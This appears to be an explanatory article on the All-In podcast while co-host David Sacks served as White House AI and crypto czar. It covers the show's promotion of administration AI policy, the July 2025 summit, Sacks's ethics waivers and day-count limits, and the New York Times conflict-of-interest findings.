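# The All-In Podcast after David Sacks became White House AI czar

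## The podcast, its hosts and the December 2024 appointment

All-In is a popular weekly American podcast about technology, business and politics. Its four hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are friends who made their money founding and investing in technology companies. They began the show in March 2020. On 5 December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump chose Sacks as White House Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and both Trump and the press called him the AI "czar". Sacks held the post from January 2025 to March 2026. During that time he had a large part in federal AI policy and kept co-hosting the show, which discussed AI policy and AI companies.

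### The show and its audience

The hosts played poker together before they started the podcast, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (2025), a Wall Street Journal profile by Sayre and Simonetti. Calacanis, the moderator, invested early in Uber and the share-trading app Robinhood. Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who runs the investment firm Social Capital, backed the workplace-messaging companies Slack and Yammer. Sacks had founded Yammer. Friedberg once worked at Google, sold a company to the agriculture group Monsanto for $1.1 billion, and now heads Ohalo, an agricultural technology business.

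Sacks was the first chief operating officer of PayPal and an early investor in Uber, SpaceX and Slack. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm. Craft managed more than $3 billion by late 2023, and most of it went into business software, according to Fortune's *Trump AI and crypto 'czar' role is being scaled back* (2024). At the time of the appointment, the firm held stakes in only a handful of pure AI companies, including xAI, which belonged to Sacks's former PayPal colleague Elon Musk.

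A typical episode opens with jokes, many of them about how rich the hosts are, and then moves to a long argument over markets, technology and government, with charts on the screen as on a business news channel. In one episode from mid-2025, Palihapitiya described a prank in a luxury hotel's guest book on Lake Como. The group then discussed a rumor that Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber and a guest on the episode, wanted a deal with a self-driving car company, possibly with Uber's help. Two of the show's regular hosts had been early investors in Uber. A large part of the show's appeal is that listeners hear about deals from people who may be in them. For the same reason, the hosts' holdings matter to anyone weighing what they say.

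Estimates of the audience vary with what gets counted. Sayre and Simonetti cited an estimate by the market research firm Podscribe of about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views per episode in July 2025, enough to put All-In among the hundred biggest podcasts in the United States. That figure counts plays, not people, so it could include the same person twice. Axios (2026) wrote in June 2026 of "hundreds of thousands" of listeners. On YouTube alone, the show had 1.1 million followers on 30 September 2026, according to CreatorDB's *Allin* (2026). That is a good audience for a talk show about interest rates and software, but far from a mass audience.

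The makeup of the audience probably matters more than its size. By the summer of 2025 cabinet secretaries and senators were frequent guests, and the hosts had gone to the White House to interview the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a visit that Friedberg called "one of the best days of my life". The show also let its hosts speak to the industry without going through reporters. In *The 'All-In' Hosts Make the Leap from Investors to Influencers*, written for the technology news site The Information, Black judged that they had used it to take back control of their public message from a hostile press and, arguably, to draw attention away from a poor couple of years in their day jobs.

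Since 2022 the hosts have also run a paid annual conference, the All-In Summit, first in Miami Beach and from 2023 in Los Angeles. For the September 2024 summit, at the University of California's Royce Hall, All-In (2024) offered one type of ticket, which cost $7,500 and required an application. The price covered two days of talks, three nights of parties and a poker tournament.

### From technology talk to Republican politics

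All-In always covered politics, but its hosts were not Trump's allies at first. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Sacks said that Trump was finished in national politics. He first backed Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, for the 2024 Republican nomination. The journalist George Packer, who profiled Sacks for The Atlantic, traced Sacks's change of mind in NPR's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026). Packer said that on the podcast Sacks took up subjects nobody had heard him raise before, such as bad trade deals and mass immigration, and attacked the big platforms for banning Trump.

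Packer thinks investors like Sacks were reacting to pressure from their younger employees, who were pushing them from the left, and from the Biden administration. The administration enforced antitrust and money-laundering law more strictly than the industry was used to, and wanted AI companies to test their systems for safety and share the results with the government. Packer is a severe critic of the alliance that followed, and his account of the investors' motives is an interpretation.

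The most important of them was a fundraiser on 6 June 2024, when Sacks and his wife, together with Palihapitiya, hosted a reception and dinner for Trump at the Sackses' house in San Francisco. An invitation that Reuters saw priced top tickets at $500,000 a couple. The evening raised about $12 million, according to Harmeet Dhillon, a member of the Republican National Committee, and one unnamed source. That figure is unaudited but has become the standard one. A week earlier, Sacks had said on All-In that many people at his level of the industry supported Trump but were afraid to say so, and that he wanted the event to make their support socially acceptable. JD Vance, the Ohio senator and former venture capitalist whom Sacks had helped bring into Trump's circle, also attended.

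Trump appeared on the show two weeks after the dinner. The chapter list for All-In's *In conversation with President Trump* (2024) starts with the big house, then covers taxes and tariffs, the federal debt, Ukraine, Israel, abortion, China, Covid and the border. It has no chapter on AI. The interview is still part of the history of AI policy, because Sacks said he had never expected to enter government until Trump came on the podcast. He made the remark in July 2025 at the Washington event where the administration presented its AI plan, as Goldman reported in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025).

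By the September 2024 conference, the show's politics were driving away some of its old audience. Bloomberg's *Musk, Sinema, Weiss to Speak at All-In Summit as Election Looms* (2024) described a startup marketing executive who had attended for two years and hosted a women's dinner there, but was staying away this time, partly over politics. Bloomberg judged that few institutions better personified Silicon Valley's partisan turn.

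The four hosts did not all take the same line, however. Vance, by then Trump's running mate, spoke at the conference, and Calacanis asked him four times whether he would have certified the 2020 election had he been vice president. Vance declined each time to say that he would, Spectrum News 13 (2024) reported, but he did say he would have asked the states to submit alternative slates of electors. Calacanis's questioning made national news three months after two of his co-hosts, Sacks and Palihapitiya, had raised millions for Trump.

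### The announcement of 5 December 2024

A month after winning the election, Trump announced on Truth Social that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration in Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency". According to Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024), Sacks was also to make the United States the leader in both fields, write a legal framework for the crypto industry, protect free speech online and steer the country away from what Trump called "Big Tech bias and censorship". The announcement set American leadership as the goal for AI but named no policy for achieving it, although Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to safety-test new models.

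Trump announced in the same post that Sacks would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of outside experts who advise the White House. Sacks ended up co-chairing it with Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration.

The AI czar post was new, so no predecessor had defined the role. It came with no department and did not require Senate confirmation. Fortune pointed out that many earlier "czars" had held formal positions in particular departments, often after a Senate vote. In *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, Nover expected the work to consist of coordinating a sprawling bureaucracy.

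On an episode shortly before the announcement, Sacks said that a "key man" clause at his firm, Craft, would probably rule out a full-time government job, but that he might consider an advisory one. Such clauses protect a fund's investors if a named partner stops working on it. After the announcement, a Craft spokeswoman confirmed that he was not leaving the firm.

Founders and investors mostly welcomed the choice. Ali Rohde, who invests in early-stage AI companies, told Fortune that startups would now have representation "at the very top", where Meta and Alphabet already had large lobbying teams. Another venture capitalist, who was not named, was broadly admiring but conceded that nobody thought of Sacks as a stellar AI expert.

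On 20 December Fortune reported that the job was already shrinking. Two people familiar with the transition said that Trump's team had first planned a straightforward leadership role but had changed it over the previous week to a general advisory one. Kratsios would in effect oversee Sacks, and Kratsios's staff would do the drafting. One of the two said the role changed because Sacks would not divest from Craft and did not want to become a full-time government employee. Full-time employment, this person said, would have required a formal confirmation process. The transition team had realized that it needed somebody to run tech policy "day in and day out".

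Sacks replied on X that the report was "total nonsense". He expected to spend half his time in Washington guiding policy and half in Silicon Valley keeping up with the technology, which he wrote was "exactly what I requested".

The two accounts are closer than the tone of the reply implies. In both, Sacks works part-time and keeps his firm. They differ on whether Trump's team had wanted more from him and reduced the job, and the evidence on that point is two anonymous sources against one interested party. Later events support each side a little. Kratsios did become director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the forecast that Sacks would supply ideas while others wrote the policy looks doubtful, since Goldman credits him and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser from venture capital, with producing the administration's AI Action Plan.

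### What a special government employee is

The arrangement was possible because Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary federal official whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Congress created the category in 1962. According to the guide *Special Government Employees*, Congress wanted conflict-of-interest rules for outside experts but accepted that few would serve if they had to give up their private careers for a temporary job. Sacks's half-and-half plan fits the limit almost exactly, since a year has about 260 weekdays. The limit is also flexible, because these employees decide for themselves what counts as a day of service, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Sacks.

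Special government employees differ from ordinary officials mainly in the rules on outside work and money. Federal law forbids regular employees to accept pay from anyone but the government for doing their government job. Special government employees are exempt from that law, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006). They may keep a private employer unless the conflict with their duties would force them to withdraw from the matters most central to their government job. Restrictions on political activity apply to them only while they are on duty.

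A special government employee, like any other government employee, must still stay out of matters that affect his own investments or those of a firm in which he is a partner. For Sacks, that included Craft's interests. He could work on such matters only under an exemption or with written permission, called an ethics waiver. The White House granted him waivers, which became the center of a long dispute.

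Some of the lesser-known rules apply directly to podcasters. An official who serves more than 60 days in a year may not take payment for speaking or writing about his current government assignments, and may not use his title to promote such work, except in a line of biography. Officials who serve fewer days face a narrower ban. The rules appear to leave a part-time adviser free to discuss AI policy on a podcast every week, as long as nobody pays him for doing so.

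So Sacks could join the White House, remain a partner at Craft Ventures and keep his place on All-In, all at once and without special legislation or a Senate vote. The main dates are these:

- **5 December 2024:** Trump announces the appointment.
- **January 2025:** Sacks starts work as AI czar.
- **23 July 2025:** All-In co-hosts the Winning the AI Race summit in Washington, where Trump presents his AI Action Plan.
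- **November 2025:** The New York Times publishes an investigation by five reporters into Sacks's investments. It concludes that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which Sacks denies, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- **March 2026:** Sacks leaves the post but stays on as co-chair of the president's science council.
- **October 2026:** Trump names Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the next AI czar.

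## How the show carried administration AI policy while Sacks was in office

All-In helped the administration publicize its AI policy between January 2025 and March 2026. The hosts gave officials and technology executives a platform, especially at the Winning the AI Race summit in Washington on 23 July 2025. Unusually for a government official, Sacks also co-hosted the weekly panel, where he explained and defended policies he had helped to write.

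### Officials as guests

The interviews with Trump's cabinet started two months after the inauguration. Summify's *All-In Podcast*, a dated list of episodes, dates Bessent's interview to 19 March 2025 and that of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to the next day. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, and Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, followed in early May. The hosts presented their guests' claims as fact in the titles "Howard Lutnick Exposes Washington's Biggest Lies" and, for Bessent's episode, "The Shocking Truth About DC Spending & Corruption".

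Other officials appeared later, including Marty Makary, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, who talked for an hour and a half in January 2026 about approving drugs faster. Synopstream's *All-in* (2026) recorded about 123,000 YouTube views for that interview, compared with about 457,000 for a regular late-March episode of the weekly panel that Sacks sat on.

Democrats also went on the show. Representatives Ro Khanna and Eric Swalwell appeared on inauguration day. In the fall of 2025 Palihapitiya and Calacanis interviewed Pete Buttigieg, Biden's transportation secretary, and spent about seven minutes of the hour on AI, automation and job loss, according to the episode notes in All-In Podcast's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. None of these guests had any executive policy to announce.

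The most senior guest was Trump. In September 2025, two months after he spoke at the hosts' summit, the podcast released a conversation they had recorded with him in the Oval Office.

### The summit of 23 July 2025

All-In organized the summit with the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. In their announcement, reprinted in Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025), the organizers promised a half-day event and Trump's first major address on AI since his return to office. The hosts on stage included one serving official and one nominee, forum co-founder Jacob Helberg, who was awaiting a State Department post.

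The setting was the Andrew Mellon Auditorium, where Franklin Roosevelt announced conscription in 1940. Goldman described plush white chairs, American flags, patriotic music and videos of giant data centers, in front of an audience of several hundred. Sacks opened by saying that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable", and the group went through the new AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations. The podcast then released the day as five episodes, which its feed, All-In Podcast's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* (2025), lists with the starting time of each chapter:

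1. The hosts and Helberg introduced the day and interviewed Kratsios for about nine minutes. Executives from the manufacturer Hadrian, Gecko Robotics and the data company Palantir followed, along with Paul Buchheit of the startup investor Y Combinator and Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration.
2. Vance, by now vice president, talked about immigration, AI policy, China and jobs. The chapter on AI policy lasted under three minutes.
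3. James Litinsky of the rare-earth miner MP Materials, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Chase Lochmiller of the data center builder Crusoe and Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke for industry.
4. Bessent, Burgum, Lutnick and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke for the cabinet.
5. Trump gave his speech, which ran for about 54 minutes, and signed executive orders on stage. This episode came out the next day.

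Trump signed three orders, one promoting exports of American AI technology, one speeding up permits for AI infrastructure, and one barring federal agencies from buying AI models with an ideological slant. In the All-In Podcast episode of 1 August 2025, *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, Sacks was pleased that the president had signed them "at the all in summit that we just hosted".

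In the same episode, Friedberg said he had about ten days to arrange the event and turned away a number of technology chiefs who wanted to speak. The cabinet secretaries heard about it and asked to take part, and he had to hurry the Treasury secretary off the stage so that the Secret Service could prepare for Trump. He credited Sacks with bringing people to the table. He said the purpose was to "dispel the negative AI narrative", especially the idea that AI exists to destroy jobs, and openly acknowledged that he had limited the speakers to make sure "that we got our message across". On stage, he had said that AI was "not destroying jobs".

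Calacanis still debated skilled-worker visas with Vance, who asked why Microsoft was laying off 9,000 people while requesting more visas. He also challenged Wright for dismissing solar power as unreliable. Two days later, he recounted both exchanges and criticized the new orders in detail on his own show, This Week in Startups, in the episode *Behind the scenes at the ALL-IN AI SUMMIT w/ POTUS, JD Vance* (2025).

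When Calacanis named his debates with the officials as his favorite moments of the summit, Friedberg called his questioning "rough and inappropriate", and Sacks told him, "You almost derailed the whole thing." Calacanis replied that Wright was a civil servant and had to answer hard questions. Sacks then admitted that Wright's chief of staff had told him the secretary loved the exchange, and that Wright was coming to the All-In Summit in September. Much of this was teasing between friends, but Calacanis, the only host who had pressed the officials, spent several minutes defending himself, and one of his critics, Sacks, was a member of the administration.

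### How often Sacks appeared

Sacks's appearances are hard to count exactly because episode titles name guests more reliably than hosts. Summify lists 24 episodes between 19 January and 9 May 2025. Three of the titles mention him, but he must have appeared in more. The first of these episodes was on 25 January, and its title ends with "Sacks is Back!" The second, on 31 January, was about the panic over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In the third, on 11 April, he debated tariffs with Larry Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, and the journalist Ezra Klein.

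Sacks kept appearing for the rest of the year, often straight from government business. In late May he spent about 18 minutes on his trip to the Middle East and the data center deals there, according to the chapter list of All-In Podcast's *Bond crisis looming?* That fall, in All-In Podcast's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Calacanis announced that Sacks would call in from a SCIF, a room the government uses for classified material. By December Sacks was complaining on air that he had to rebut claims about AI and jobs "every week now". But Calacanis still greeted the full panel of four as something of a treat, so Sacks appeared regularly but sometimes missed a show.

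### Explaining the Action Plan

The 1 August episode came nine days after Trump presented the plan and signed the three orders. Sacks compared the speech to John F. Kennedy's declaration of a space race and predicted that the idea of an AI race would dominate policy for years. He then called the order on ideological bias, or "woke AI", his personal favorite. He said Biden's order on AI had contained something like 20 pages encouraging developers to build diversity, equity and inclusion into their models. No one else on the episode questioned that description.

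Friedberg asked whether the new order restricted what private companies' models could say or only set terms for selling to the government. Sacks confirmed that it covered only federal purchases. He said a company could sell a biased model to anyone else, and that the drafters had been careful about the First Amendment. Friedberg then asked whether the problem was still widespread. Sacks said it had been a much bigger concern six months earlier and seemed to be going away on its own, but he wanted to make sure it "doesn't come back from the dead".

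Official announcements seldom include useful admissions like these. Sacks had also called the order a "shot across the bow" of Silicon Valley companies, telling them to play it straight. That description doesn't fit well with a rule that only governs purchasing. Friedberg didn't pursue the point, but if the order was meant to warn the whole industry, its effect on what private companies build could be much wider than its legal reach.

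The main disagreement was over copyright. Trump had said that AI companies could not be expected to negotiate a deal for every article and book they train on. Sacks agreed, and argued that China would train on everything, pirated or not, and win. Calacanis, who has spent much of his career in publishing, called the China argument "bullshit" and said, "Just because China steals IP does not mean you get to steal from Americans." He wanted more licensing deals like Amazon's agreement to pay the New York Times $20 million a year. Palihapitiya expected copyrights to become worthless, and mentioned that Beast, a video company whose board discussions he had joined, had licensed its content to OpenAI.

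Calacanis acknowledged that he had a personal stake in the issue, but he made Sacks defend the president's position against a serious objection. He also asked whether OpenAI had the right to train on posts from Musk's platform X, and Sacks said he did not know.

### Defending the order against state AI laws

The hosts discussed a "frenzy" of state AI rules in the fall of 2025 and the need for a federal framework in early November, before the White House acted. On 11 December Trump signed an order instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks had helped shape the order. It also threatened states with funding cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Czar Sacks on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025).

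Eight days later, in All-In Podcast's *Bernie Sanders* (2025), Calacanis introduced Sacks as "our SGE", short for special government employee. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a moratorium on new data centers. Sacks said the proposal exposed the critics of Trump's order. He said they had accused the president of trampling on states' rights, yet Sanders would stop data centers even in states that wanted them. He called the talk of states' rights "a red herring" and said a growing number of people really wanted to stop all progress. He warned that this would hand the lead to China.

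The argument is weak because it treats one senator's proposal as the hidden motive of everyone who objected to the order. A person can want data centers and still believe that states may regulate AI. Calacanis thanked Sacks and turned to Friedberg, who said that politicians were using fear of AI to gain power. Nobody discussed the legal objection to the order, which listeners could have found elsewhere that week. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) featured Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who had written that the order would be dead on arrival in court.

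Calacanis pushed harder on China. He had asked at the start why Americans worried about their jobs should care about beating it, and after hearing everyone out he said that "beating China does not matter to the average American". Parents with a rising energy bill and a child leaving college in debt, he argued, had other worries. Sacks answered with figures from the investment company Vanguard. Jobs had grown by 1.7 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI and 0.8 percent elsewhere, while wages had grown by 3.8 percent and 0.7 percent respectively. He allowed that job losses might still come, but moved on before anyone could ask whether AI had caused the better growth. The figures are evidence against the idea that AI had already eliminated many office jobs, but they cannot show that AI was the reason exposed occupations did better.

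Sacks then blamed the public's mood on a few billionaires who, he said, had put more than a billion dollars into a "Doomer industrial complex" with hundreds of front organizations. He named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin as donors, and cited a Semafor report that one of these groups, the Future of Life Institute, had funded journalism fellowships at major publications. Calacanis pointed out that Sacks brought this up every week. "Let's say that's all true," he said, and asked what the plan was to persuade Americans. Sacks first blamed the technology companies for explaining the benefits badly.

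Sacks returned to state laws on 23 January 2026, in an episode with Kratsios that Spoken Goods' *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* summarizes. The argument this time was more practical: states had more than 1,200 AI bills in progress, and a young company would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules that a large one could afford. The government wanted a light national standard, but Congress would need 60 votes in the Senate to override state law. States would keep control of matters such as child safety and data center permits. These limits had not come up in the December quarrel over Sanders.

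### One policy line, with a gap in it

The message hardly changed from the summit to January. It was that government should make few rules for AI, that one national standard should replace the states' laws, and that the main danger was that China would win. On regulation, Vance said at the summit, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders."

Sacks cited China in arguing against licensing fees for authors, a pause on data centers and state regulation. Yet in December 2025 the White House decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. *White House Greenlights H200 Exports, DOE Unveils Genesis Mission*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticized the decision. Sacks's goal of making American technology the world's standard could justify such sales, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument that the country cannot afford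 to pay authors because of China. A skeptical interviewer would have pressed Sacks to explain the conflict.

### How the show compares with official channels

Sacks and Trump promoted the state-law order through several channels within about a week, which makes it useful for comparing the podcast with other media. Trump signed it in the Oval Office in front of reporters. The next day Sacks gave two Bloomberg television journalists an eight-and-a-half-minute interview, in which he argued, as he did on the podcast, that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would burden startups. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) shows that the journalists also asked which states the order targeted. Nobody asked him that when he defended the order on All-In, where he had far more time.

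Oval Office questions and television interviews are both imperfect tests, because the White House decides which reporters to let into the Oval Office and television interviews are short. But unlike the All-In hosts, the reporters did not run a business with the person they were questioning.

Everything Sacks said on the show was on the record and can be replayed, which in that respect makes it a better source than the anonymous briefings behind much Washington reporting. It is less clear what his words committed the government to. During the copyright argument he said, "I think it would be okay to let people opt out" of having their websites used for training. That could have been administration policy, a proposal he planned to make inside the White House, or a passing thought. An official statement would have either made his meaning clear or omitted the remark.

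Listeners knew that Sacks worked for the government but could not easily tell when he was speaking for it. In the August episode, he used "we" to mean the podcast when he talked about hosting the summit, and a few minutes later he used it to mean the federal government when he explained what it would refuse to buy. The attack on the three donors raises the same problem. It passed as banter on All-In, but in a White House press release it would have read as a government accusation against private citizens.

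The best argument for the format is that the person responsible for a policy explained it at length, took follow-up questions and sometimes conceded a point. Friedberg's questions about the "woke AI" order helped clarify what it covered. Sacks also debated opponents such as Summers and Klein on the show, though about tariffs rather than AI.

However, the questioners were his friends, and they were investors in the industry his policies affected. They were good at getting him to explain what a policy meant but much less interested in whether it was lawful or wise. Calacanis asked the hardest questions, mostly on subjects he already cared about. The hosts could also avoid a subject that was awkward for them. Sayre and Simonetti reported that after Trump and Musk, both allies of the hosts, fell out in June 2025, the hosts at first skipped over the fight and took it up only in July, when it flared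 up again.

Palihapitiya, speaking as an investor, said the speech, the orders and Trump's tax and spending law gave "those of us that are in these markets a ton of runway". He said he came away from the summit "really risk on", investors' slang for being eager to make riskier investments.

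## Investments, ethics waivers and the conflict-of-interest dispute

As private investors, Palihapitiya and Friedberg could praise a policy and make money from it. Sacks held a federal office, so by default he had to stay out of policies that affected his investments. The White House lifted much of that restriction with two ethics waivers. His critics argued that the waivers were improper, that he might have exceeded the time limit on his job, and that he was using the office to build up the podcast.

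### The law

The rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It forbids an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a government matter in which he has a financial interest, and giving advice counts as taking part. His interests include those of his spouse, minor children and general partners, and those of any organization where he is a general partner, which is why Craft's stakes mattered. The matter's effect on the investment must be "direct and predictable", according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016).

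An official in this position can sell the investment, recuse himself from the matter or get a waiver. To get a waiver, he must fully disclose the interest to the official responsible for his appointment, who must then find in writing, in advance, that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. His own administration applies this test, which concerns the interest's likely effect on his judgment rather than how much he might gain.

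When Trump announced the appointment, Bloomberg expected Sacks to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings. The White House said he did so until he had sold the holdings or received a waiver for them.

### The two waivers

White House counsel David Warrington signed the cryptocurrency waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported that the waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This meant Sacks could help write rules for the whole industry, but the waiver did not cover a contract or a case involving one named company.

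By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that he kept stakes in BitGo, which stores crypto for its customers, and the Bitcoin developer Lightning Labs. BitGo made up about 2.5 percent of his total assets and Lightning Labs about 1.1 percent. In a letter examining the waiver, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, put his remaining private crypto stakes at under 3.8 percent of his investment assets.

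Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, cited an estimate that put David Sacks's net worth at $2 billion. If his investments were worth that much, even 3.8 percent of them would be $76 million.

Accounts differ on the date of the AI waiver. TechCrunch's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dated it to June 2025, but The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* reported that Sacks received both waivers in March. The White House probably issued the AI waiver in March and published it later, since Axios (2025) reported that the memo went online on 13 June. If so, it was not yet online in May, when Sacks negotiated a large sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and promoted it on All-In.

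According to the AI waiver, Sacks was selling stakes in the largest AI and cloud companies, including Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI. The White House said he had sold, or started to sell, "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might pose a conflict. That figure depends on which companies the White House thought might pose a conflict. In one waiver, it said many of his software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", though it expected many eventually would.

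Sacks has said that the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the office had decided which types of AI company he should sell. It may well have done so, but the crypto waiver says only that the White House consulted the office and that the decision was the White House's. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver. In May Warren asked the office what it had recommended and whether the White House had followed its advice.

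### Counting the days

The number of days Sacks worked mattered because the White House had justified the looser rules partly on the grounds that special government employees serve only temporarily. On 17 September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), whether he had passed the limit of 130 days in a year. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since 20 January, or on 25 July if he had worked only business days.

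Both dates rest on unproven assumptions. Craft had told a newspaper that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House had said that only days he worked as czar counted. The lawmakers asked Sacks to list those days and say whether he had taken White House meetings or answered emails while in California.

Robert Cusick, then director of the Office of Government Ethics, set out how agencies should count workdays in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (2007). Part of a day counts as a full day. An unpaid official can leave out a day on which he only filled in paperwork, sent a brief message or did a little reading, but he can't leave out a day with numerous messages just because each was short.

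The White House was therefore right that days without government work do not count. But a day of government work counts wherever Sacks did it, and Smith (2025), in *David Sacks’ rules for success in Trump’s Washington*, described him as carefully tracking his days in Washington. Smith wrote in September that Sacks still had days to spare. If Sacks counted only his days in the capital, he could have left out an afternoon of government calls from San Francisco.

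Sacks said on 26 March 2026 that he had "used up" his 130 days, according to The Hill's *David Sacks says he's no longer White House AI, crypto czar*. That was about 61 weeks after 20 January 2025, so he would have worked a little over two days a week, roughly the half-time schedule he had announced in December 2024. That is not much time for someone who helped write the Action Plan, traveled to the Middle East, promoted a crypto bill in Congress and pushed for an order against state AI laws.

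No source treats recording All-In as a day of government work. Cusick's memo predates the podcast and has no rule for media appearances, and the lawmakers did not ask about the show. A long on-air defense of an order Sacks had helped to shape is more than a brief message, but it counts only if he was speaking as an official, which was seldom clear. If every weekly episode had counted as a separate day, the show would have used up to 60 of his 130 days, but some recordings must have fallen on days he was already working for the government.

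Exceeding the 130-day limit would not in itself have broken the law. The agency sets an employee's status by estimating in advance how many days they will serve, and Cusick wrote that this status holds for the whole year even if the employee serves longer. The agency must then make a new estimate that takes the past year into account. A large overrun in 2025 would have made it hard to justify keeping Sacks on the same terms in 2026.

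### What the Times investigation found

The Times published its investigation on 30 November 2025. The reporters analyzed Sacks's financial disclosures, compared how they labeled companies with how the companies described themselves, and interviewed people who knew about White House discussions. They counted 708 technology investments, held directly or through Craft, of which at least 449 had ties to AI.

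The filings labeled only 11 of those 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Palantir, for example, appeared as "software as a service", although it advertises AI-powered automation on its website. Forty-one of the companies had AI in their names.

The count of 449 is broad. By late 2025 it was becoming unusual for a software company not to advertise some AI feature, so a mention of AI on a company's website is weak evidence that federal AI policy would change its value. But the White House's labels look too narrow, particularly for companies such as Resemble.AI, and the White House itself expected many of the others to adopt AI. Sacks's decisions could probably affect somewhere between 11 and 449 of the companies.

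The public filings, which rely on what Sacks himself reported, omit the value of the AI and crypto stakes he kept and the dates he sold the others. These omissions matter more than the labels because they prevent outsiders from working out whether he made or lost money while in office, or checking that he stayed out of a matter until he had sold the related shares.

The Times also connected particular policies and deals to Sacks's interests and those of his associates. Hoffman and the companies answered most of these charges directly:

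| What the Times reported | Reply |
|---|---|
| Sacks worked to remove limits on foreign chip sales and struck a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make up to $200 billion. | Hoffman said that he had consulted many people and that none of his holdings benefited from the deal. |
| The Action Plan promoted autonomous drones and other military AI. Sacks had stakes in defense companies including Anduril, which announced a $159 million Army contract in September. | Anduril said its work with the Army predated the plan. Hoffman called military AI an "obvious idea" to include. |
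| Sacks backed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a price of $1. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers. | Hoffman said the act contained "no specific benefit" for BitGo. |
| Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, mentioned Sacks's White House role when it announced funding from Craft. | Vultron's chief executive said the company had secured the money before Sacks took office. |
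| Sacks stayed on the board of Glue, an AI chat company that announced new funding from Craft and others in October. | Hoffman said the rules allowed it and that Glue had completed the funding in 2024. |

The replies on Vultron and Glue are good if the dates are right, although Vultron's announcement suggests that Sacks's title had some advertising value. The BitGo reply is weaker because a law can raise a company's value without singling it out, which is why Sacks needed a waiver for industry-wide rules. The Times showed that Nvidia, whose chief executive had grown close to Sacks, benefited greatly, but it did not report that Sacks owned Nvidia shares. He would have gained indirectly, from growth in the AI industry as a whole.

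### The money around the podcast

The Times considered the July summit the clearest example of Sacks's mixed interests. He first planned for All-In to host it alone. The Times saw a proposal for potential sponsors to pay the podcast $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at a summit "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators".

According to two people familiar with the matter, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worried that the government would seem to be promoting All-In and called for the summit to have a co-host. Hoffman said that Sacks then approached the organizers of the Hill and Valley Forum. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the summit, and the organizers would not disclose what they paid. Hoffman said that All-In lost money on the summit and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred".

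Her answer addresses what happened at the event, but she did not deny that the podcast had offered the packages. All-In had tried to sell access to an event with the president while one of its hosts was the president's adviser on the event's subject. Even if the event lost money, hosting the president and half the cabinet can benefit a business in ways that the event's accounts do not show.

The investigation also found that Sacks's government post had raised the podcast's profile, partly through the White House visits and cabinet interviews. The show had six million downloads a month. Ticket sales for the All-In Summit in Los Angeles rose from about $15 million in 2024 to $21 million in 2025, and in June the podcast launched a tequila at $1,200 a bottle. Hoffman said that Sacks had given up podcast revenue related to AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could share in ticket and tequila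 income. Jon Haile, the podcast's chief executive, did not respond to the reporters.

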